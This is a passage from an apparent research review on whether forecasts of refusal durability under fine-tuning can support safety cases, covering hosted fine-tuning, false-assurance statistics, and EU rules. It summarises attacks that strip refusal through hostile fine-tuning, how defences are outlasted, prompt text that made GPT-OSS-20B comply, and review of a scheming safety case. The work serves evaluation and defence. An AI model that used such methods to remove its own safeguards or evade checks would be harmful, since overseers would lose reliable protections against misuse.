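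Guo and colleagues give more direct evidence that a measurement made at release can go out of date. They measured how sensitive a model's behaviour on safety data is to small changes in its weights. Safety training made the behaviour less sensitive, and ordinary fine-tuning then made it more sensitive again to changes in parts of the last layers. If a developer mapped the sensitive weights at release, the map would be inaccurate after such fine-tuning.

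The argument that mechanistic forecasts will fail as the defences did rests only on analogy. Nobody seems to have measured how the accuracy of a mechanistic forecast of refusal changes as a hostile fine-tuning run gets longer.

The analogy is also imperfect, because a defence fails whenever refusal collapses, but a collapse makes a forecast wrong only if the forecast was that refusal would survive. If a developer forecasts that refusal will collapse within 200 steps, a hostile user who makes it collapse in 150 has confirmed the forecast. Locality is also less of a problem for a forecast of quick collapse, because the measurements have to stay accurate for only a short run. Developers would most like to cite a forecast that refusal will survive a long attack, but that forecast is the most exposed to this problem.

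A forecaster can reduce the risk of error by stating how far the model may move before the forecast stops applying. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' penalty on the distance moved could keep a cooperative user's model within that range. A hostile user will leave out the penalty, and once the model moves out of range, the forecast gives the developer no information about the rest of the run.

### Hosted fine-tuning

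A host controls the method, settings and length of each fine-tuning run, so it can enforce limits that an open-weight developer can only assume. Hossain and colleagues note that defences which act during fine-tuning, or repair a model afterwards, depend on this kind of control. A host could also pause a long run and make a new forecast from the current weights, so that each forecast had to cover only a small change in the weights.

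Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can still attack the model through the training data. Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised harmful training data as an open problem for hosted fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues cite attacks in which the data pass a provider's moderation and still make the model harmful. The host therefore still needs a worst-case forecast, but only over the choice of data, because the method, settings and length of training are already fixed. It would also have to limit the total training across successive runs, because a customer could otherwise get around a cap on each run by fine-tuning the result again.

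This is by far the most promising setting for a forecast that has to withstand hostile users. The range is small enough for testers to search hard, and if they miss an attack, the host can still withdraw the model.

### A minimum cost instead of permanence

Qi and colleagues compare durability claims to the ratings of household safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful even though it doesn't mean the safe is impossible to open. A developer could likewise claim that removing refusal takes at least 2,000 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, without claiming that refusal is permanent. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar claim when they reported that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps.

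A claim that sets a minimum reversal budget is more honest than a claim of permanence, but it is still about the worst case, so a single attack that succeeds with a smaller budget refutes it. A mechanistic forecast would be valuable here if it gave a reason to think that no such attack existed, but current methods don't provide one.

A tester who uses too low a learning rate can easily overestimate the minimum number of steps. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared earlier defences by counting the steps a model needed to relearn biological knowledge to a score of 60%. At the lowest learning rate, a model defended with TAR hadn't reached that score after 510 steps. At the two highest rates, it took about 66. Even one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took only about 126 steps at the highest rate, although it started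 at 40.8% and so had less to learn.

Rosati and colleagues also tried to prove a minimum. They developed a method that leaves a model's answers essentially unchanged but makes further training extremely slow, and they proved that it works against users who aren't trying to get round it. But they also proved that a well-informed attacker can undo this defence, and a broad class of others that work by slowing training, by training a larger model. The extra computing this requires grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength, so making the defence 100 times stronger, from slowing training by a factor of 10 to a factor of 1,000, would only roughly triple the extra computing an attacker needs.

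The number of steps also doesn't account for the attacker's skill. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a bad actor may have another AI model to help with the engineering. Expertise is then less of an obstacle, and the main one left is the cost of computing and data. A minimum-cost claim may be enough for accidental damage and casual misuse, where a modest obstacle stops most people. Against a well-resourced attacker, it supports a release only if the cost is high compared with what the attacker stands to gain.

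### When the attack ruins the model

An attacker usually wants a model that is willing to help and competent, so a developer could count a fine-tuning run as a failed attack if it makes the model comply but badly damages its abilities. The durability claim would then be that no run in F within budget B produces a model with harmful compliance above t *and* capability of at least c, where c is a capability floor.

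Some attacks ruin the model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without regard to its abilities, the model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. VAA on Qwen3 ended with a capability score of 0.255, roughly what guessing would score on tests that mostly offer four options. Rosati and colleagues count such a collapse as a success for the defence.

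But it protects a model only if every effective attack has the same drawback. Hossain and colleagues found the scores above 0.74 for all 21 models in versions that had lost at most 10% of their knowledge score, so an attacker who ruined one copy could go back to the original weights and try another attack. The choice of c also matters. Zephyr with CTRAP lost about seven points of capability while its harmfulness rose to 0.521, and many attackers would accept that loss.

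A forecaster would have to predict both capability and compliance for the same run. Defences such as TAR may also make the model worse for people who never attack it. Qi and colleagues found that a version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on grade-school maths problems from 74.4% to 4.8% before any further fine-tuning. It also raised the rate of harmful answers on one safety test from 4.3% to 18.8%, possibly because training the model to lose dangerous knowledge had weakened its ordinary refusals.

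## What validation would a safety case require of a forecast?

A host that relies on a forecast has to persuade someone else, such as a regulator or its own board, that the forecast is probably right. Safety cases are meant for this. Writing one out for hosted fine-tuning shows which parts of the argument a forecast could supply and how low its error rate would have to be.

### How a safety case works

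Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Other industries took them up after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough to make a system safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case for the most capable AI systems might contain. It would have *objectives*, such as keeping a risk below some threshold, *arguments* that the system meets them, *evidence* for the arguments, and a *scope*, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. Readers should presume that the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise. A list of test results isn't a safety case, because it leaves out why those results show that the system is safe enough.

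Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual structure of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model can't write working malware". Evidence is a fact that readers can trust, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for instance that the test was easier than anything a real attacker would need the model to do. Lee and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence, including mechanistic evidence, expert judgement and data from real use.

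They also explain why AI systems fit this tradition badly. A traditional case assumes that engineers can approve a design and then freeze it, but fine-tuning can change a model's risks after approval. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case allows a certain amount of further training before the developer has to write a new case. That allowance serves the same purpose as the budget B. A hosted service has a harder problem because every customer's run produces a new model. Its safety case has to cover models that don't exist yet, so a forecast would be useful.

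### A safety case for one hosted service

Suppose a host offers LoRA fine-tuning with fixed settings, on data that has passed a content check, and limits each customer to 1,000 examples. The host's main claim is that refusal survives any run the service allows, meaning that harmful compliance on a fixed test stays at or below 5%. That claim depends on several smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Can a forecast supply it? |
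|---|---|---|
| Customers can't leave F, or exceed B by fine-tuning repeatedly | Audits of the settings, data checks and records | No |
| No run in F weakens the refusal direction by more than 30% | The forecast and its past record | Yes: the forecast enters here |
| With 70% of its strength left, the direction keeps compliance at or below 5% | Experiments that weaken the direction in steps | Only in part, since the fine-tuned model may respond differently |
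| No run in F teaches the model a way round the direction | Attacks, and searches for new mechanisms | Only if it also covers replacement and bypasses |
| A compliance rate of 5% is safe enough | Estimates of real-world misuse | No |
| If another claim is wrong, the host will find out in time | Tests of finished models, monitoring | No |

The case also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones that matter, that the underlying model stays the same, and that future customers' data resemble the data used to measure the forecast's accuracy. The host should state these assumptions. To support the claim about finding mistakes in time, the host could borrow from the AI Security Institute's example safety case. In that example, the developer keeps measuring risk after release, for instance by paying people who find jailbreaks, and improves its safeguards if the risk becomes unacceptable.

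The weakest step is the inference from the forecast's record to the claim that *no* run in F will weaken the direction by more than 30%. A record of past runs can support the claim that few runs will do so, but not a claim about every run. Feakins and colleagues criticise an existing template for AI safety cases for attaching evidence directly to a claim without an argument connecting them. A host that cited only its forecaster's accuracy would make the same mistake. To avoid it, the host would have to reduce its main claim to a probability or give a reason to think that untried runs will behave like past ones.

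### How often can the forecast be wrong?

Classifying a fragile model as durable is the more dangerous mistake. The *false assurance rate* is the share of fragile models that a forecast classifies as durable. A safety case needs this rate to be far lower than the forecast's overall accuracy might suggest.

In a hypothetical example, a developer screens 1,000 candidate models, 800 of them fragile, using a forecast that is right 90% of the time for both fragile and durable models.

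| | Forecast: durable | Forecast: fragile |
|---|---|---|
| 200 durable models | 180 | 20 |
| 800 fragile models | 80 | 720 |

The forecast calls 260 models durable, and 80 of those, or 31%, are fragile. In general:

share of "durable" verdicts that are wrong = qf / [qf + (1 − q)s]

If 80% of models are fragile and the forecast recognises 90% of the durable ones, its false assurance rate (the share of fragile models it calls durable) must be about 0.23% for only 1% of its "durable" verdicts to be wrong. In a set of 1,000 models, it could call fewer than two of the 800 fragile ones durable.

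To claim with 95% confidence that f is no higher than 0.23%, a forecaster would need to make no errors on about 1,300 independent fragile cases. If f were 0.23%, the chance of seeing no errors in n such cases would be (1 − 0.0023)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 1,300. If the forecaster made one error, the requirement would rise to about 2,100 cases.

A perfect record over a few cases is very weak evidence that a forecast is reliable. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example from research on refusal. The researchers inserted text into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning that made harmful requests look innocent, and the model still refused all seven. This was weak evidence that its refusals were irreversible. By a common rule of thumb, no events in n cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/n, so the model's true compliance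 rate could have been as high as 43%. In a later experiment, strong text of the same kind made the model comply with 6 of 10 requests.

The required rate also depends on how common fragile models are. If only 200 of the 1,000 candidates were fragile, the same forecast would be wrong in 2.7% of its durable verdicts. But assuming that 80% are durable may be too optimistic for open-weight models, since Hossain and colleagues found a highly damaging attack on all 21 they altered.

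A more cautious forecast must meet a stricter standard. If it labels a model durable only when the signs are very strong, and so identifies half of the durable models instead of 90%, it has fewer correct durable verdicts to offset its errors, and the permitted false assurance rate drops to 0.13%. A forecast that labels every model fragile never gives false assurance and is right 80% of the time in this example, but it is useless for deciding what to release. Anyone who reports f should therefore also report s.

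A second source of evidence helps much more. Suppose the developer also attacks each model that the forecast calls durable, and the attacks expose 95% of the fragile ones. Only 4 of the 80 fragile models would still be approved, alongside 180 durable ones, so about 2% of approved models would be fragile. To reduce that to 1%, the forecast would need a false assurance rate of about 4.5%, which it could demonstrate by correctly classifying all 65 models in a test set of fragile models. This works only if the attacks and the forecast tend to miss different models. If both concentrate on the same refusal direction, they may well miss the same ones.

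### Why 1,300 checkpoints are not 1,300 cases

A forecaster could easily collect many cases by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. But checkpoints from one family of models share a design and most of their pretraining data, and they probably refuse requests in much the same way. A forecast that is right or wrong about one checkpoint is therefore likely to be right or wrong about the others, so testing more of them adds little evidence.

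Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In this formula, m is the number of cases in each family, and ρ is the correlation between the forecast's errors within a family. With 100 checkpoints from each of 13 families and a ρ of 0.5, the 1,300 cases are equivalent to about 26 independent ones. A perfect record on 26 independent cases rules out only false assurance rates above about 11%. If ρ is 1, the 1,300 cases are equivalent to just 13, and the limit is about 21%. Fine-tuned copies of the same base model raise the same problem.

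Finding independently developed models with their own safety training is much harder than getting the computing power. At the pace of the slower of Wang and colleagues' LoRA runs on Qwen3-14B, 1,300 runs would take about 900 hours on one processor. A thorough search for damaging runs would multiply that time, but a large company could afford it.

A host can partly avoid this shortage by making its claim about a single model. Each case is then a customer's fine-tuning run on that model, so the host needs 1,300 damaging runs instead of 1,300 fragile models. The runs still have to differ in ways that matter. A thousand runs on random samples from Alpaca would teach the model much the same thing, so they would count as far fewer than a thousand cases.

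### Rules for a fair test

A forecaster should deposit each forecast with an outsider before the run begins. The deposit should specify the model's exact weights, the values of F, B and t, the mechanism, how it will be measured, and the rule for scoring the result. It should also include details such as scaling factors, because Wang and colleagues left room for doubt about when they chose theirs.

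Plans sometimes have to change because a measurement turns out to be faulty. When this happens, Reblitz-Richardson's project publishes dated amendments so that readers can tell which decisions came after the results. The plan should also define the conditions a test must meet to be valid. Quirke (2026) set such conditions in advance for some experiments in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a study of how language models do simple computations. If an experiment did not meet them, its result counted neither for nor against the hypothesis.

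Forecasters also need an agreed way to tell reuse from replacement, since otherwise each can choose a definition that fits the outcome. One option is to measure how much refusal depends on the old mechanism before and after fine-tuning. For example, suppose blocking the refusal direction originally lowers a model's refusal rate from 95% to 5%, a drop of 90 points. If blocking it after fine-tuning lowers the rate from 93% to 13%, the drop is 80 points, and the model still relies on the old direction. If the rate falls only from 93% to 83%, the drop is 10 points, and refusal now depends mostly on something else. Forecasters should set the cut-offs before the run, which matters more than the exact values. They could agree to call it reuse when at least 70% of the original drop remains, replacement when less than 30% remains, and mixed in between.

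This measure doesn't work if the model has stopped refusing, because there is no refusal left for blocking the direction to reduce. Researchers could strengthen the direction instead. If refusal comes back, the later layers can still respond to the old mechanism, and fine-tuning has probably weakened or bypassed that mechanism.

The test runs should include models, datasets and training methods that played no part in developing the forecast. If the durability claim is meant to cover full fine-tuning of other model families, a forecasting method developed on Qwen models with LoRA should be tested on that too. Each test should also be repeated with many random seeds. If refusal collapses on one seed in 20, a test with five seeds has a 77% chance of missing the collapse, and a tester needs 59 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it.

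A forecast should be a probability, because a safety case has to combine it with other uncertain evidence. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, refusal survives in about 90% of the runs where its forecast chance of survival was 90%. A common overall measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of survival and o is 1 if refusal survived and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

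The score makes it easy to compare a forecast with simple alternatives. In the invented example, someone who knew nothing about the individual models could give each a 20% chance of being durable and score 0.16. The forecast that is right 90% of the time would score 0.10 if every verdict were stated as certain, which isn't a dramatic improvement. Other baselines worth beating are a forecast of no change, an extrapolation from a short trial run, and a reward model given only the training data.

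### Does the forecast name the right mechanism?

A forecaster also needs evidence that the forecast names the right mechanism, because that mechanism is the developer's reason to trust the forecast on untried fine-tuning runs. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence about a model's internals, using refusal as an example.

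| Evidence | Finding | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational | Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Researchers can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal under the conditions tried | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
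| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a certain change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. They attribute this to the field's loose vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. They also consider counterfactual claims largely impossible to verify without specially controlled data, so if a safety case required such claims, hardly anyone could make one.

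Interventional evidence is a more realistic minimum. Arditi and colleagues provided it for the refusal direction by strengthening and blocking that direction. But an intervention on the current model doesn't establish how the fine-tuned model will work. A forecast that refusal will survive because the direction will survive assumes that the fine-tuned model will still depend on the direction. To check this, researchers have to repeat the intervention after fine-tuning.

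Quirke's experiments give a reason to require that second test. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five attention heads damaged the model's ability to add and subtract clock times, and restoring the leading head's normal activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. If this head determined which operation the model performs, copying its activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The copy raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control copy from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying general context rather than an instruction to add.

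Quirke ran the full version of this test on about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task and found clean transfer in none of those tested. The tested heads perform simple computations, and the result doesn't rule out transfer in other components. Still, if a component's role can fail to carry over between prompts in the same model, it could also fail to carry over after fine-tuning.

The measurements can fail too. Reblitz-Richardson describes six that gave plausible but misleading numbers in research on refusal and moral judgement. One measured how far a direction lay within a small group of moral directions. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the point in the prompt where the model decides whether to refuse, directions already known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. A safety case couldn't use this measurement to show that a direction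 is absent, because it failed to detect the directions it was built to find.

A researcher could make the same mistake by reporting that a new refusal mechanism has replaced the old one because the old refusal direction seems to have disappeared. A positive control can guard against this by testing the instrument on cases where the answer is already known. Coalson and Hong's method could supply some such cases, since it trains a model to refuse while its old refusal directions are blocked. An instrument that detected no new mechanism in such a model would be unfit to score forecasts.

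Causal tests also need comparisons with random changes. Reblitz-Richardson's project found that pushing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations along a harmfulness direction reversed 23% of its decisions about whether to comply. In a later check, the push reversed none, while random pushes of the same size reversed many. These lessons come from one research programme and four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the models, so nobody knows how common such errors are elsewhere.

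### Trying to prove the forecast wrong

The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* points out that failed attacks are good evidence only if the attackers were capable and had a reason to try hard. To test a forecast, a host could give a team of attackers the model, the registered forecast and the budget B, and pay them for each run in F that breaks a model that was forecast to be durable.

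The accuracy of the measured false assurance rate also depends on how good these attackers are. If they miss the run that would break a model, the scorer will record the model as durable and count a forecast that made the same mistake as correct. Weak attacks therefore tend to make a forecast look more reliable than it is.

### What happened when outsiders reviewed a real safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's public argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that causing such harm would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of the model's own situation, and that tests showed the model lacked at least one of them. Six reviewers spent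 about four person-months reviewing the argument.

The reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They considered whether the tests measured the right abilities, how clearly the model had failed them, and how far that failure would carry over to deployment. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the abilities on DeepMind's own tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment. The stealth tests were also less independent than their number suggested, as are checkpoints from one family.

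The reviewers chose not to publish numerical weights because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two who weighed the evidence found that doing so forced them to examine it from different angles, but that the output wasn't directly useful. A forecaster with a long record of registered predictions could provide firmer evidence, since reviewers could count its errors.

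Tests would still differ from deployment, because customers may submit data unlike anything in the forecaster's tests. A host could reduce this difference by testing the forecast on a random sample of its customers' past fine-tuning jobs, with their permission.

Barrett and colleagues also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. They pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without anyone hiding anything. The corresponding premise in the hosted safety case is that compliance can't rise much while the refusal direction keeps most of its strength. If that premise is false, the safety case could fail even with a perfectly accurate forecast of the direction's strength.

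DeepMind had listed possible objections to its own safety case, but it hadn't estimated how much risk those objections left or explained why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the case to decide on deployment. They attribute the gaps they found to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

They also concluded that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance when a model might cause severe harm. That is a reason to examine both the model's internals and how the company develops its models. Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI safety cases, which in their view rely too much on tests at the point of deployment. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. A forecast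 of safety training could add evidence about development, because a developer would use it to choose a training method, and the safety case could record that choice and the reasons for it.

### What European regulators expect

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already commits signatories to safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, given how they release the model. Its examples of mitigations include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, so safety training counts as one. The measure doesn't define "sufficiently robust" or set a budget or tolerance. It covers large-scale "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so a model's willingness to write an ordinary phishing email would probably fall outside it.

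Developers also have to test how well their mitigations work under fine-tuning attacks, and to test more thoroughly the more the safety argument depends on those mitigations. The European Commission expects developers, when testing, to consider the probability that a mitigation's effectiveness will change. A forecast could help estimate that probability, but it couldn't replace the test.

The code's rules on safety margins bear on forecasts more directly. A developer must leave a margin for uncertainty in its risk assessments and must consider, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A forecaster without a track record would give the developer no such history to consider. The developer must also report the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, and the limits of F and B would be a natural way to express them. Further training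 that materially changes a model's capabilities or tendencies is a reason to update the report.

Outside evaluators should normally take part in the assessment, with access to activations and gradients where appropriate. This access would let them check a mechanistic forecast themselves instead of relying on the developer's account.

### How published forecasts measure up

No published forecast comes close to meeting the whole standard. The table gives credit for a requirement if any method has met part of it, even if that method did not forecast refusal.

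| Requirement | What would meet it | What published forecasts have met |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An outsider holds the full forecast before the run | Several methods compute scores before training, but nobody seems to have registered a forecast with an outsider |
| Measures of reuse and replacement | Shared definitions with fixed cut-offs | Not met |
| Held-out tests | Success on new models, datasets and training methods | Partly: Xiao Wang and colleagues' rankings carried over to larger Qwen models and to full fine-tuning |
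| Repeated seeds | Enough runs to reveal rare collapses | Partly: Luo, Wang and Tang repeated each task 1,500 times, but none of the tasks concerned safety |
| Calibrated probabilities | Stated chances of survival that match the outcomes | Not met for refusal |
| Simple baselines | Clear improvement on guesses that use no internals | Partly: Xiao Wang and colleagues beat a reward model, but Wang and colleagues' forecasts of unsafe answers barely beat "no change" |
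| Causal tests | Interventions before and after the run, with controls | Partly: Nadaf blocked persona directions during training, but did not forecast how they would change |
| Adversarial runs | Capable attackers fail to find errors within F and B | Not met |
| Independent review | Outsiders repeat the tests and examine the argument | Nobody seems to have done this for a forecast of refusal |
| Low false assurance rate | About 1,300 independent fragile cases without an error, in the invented example | Not met: nobody has reported this rate for refusal |
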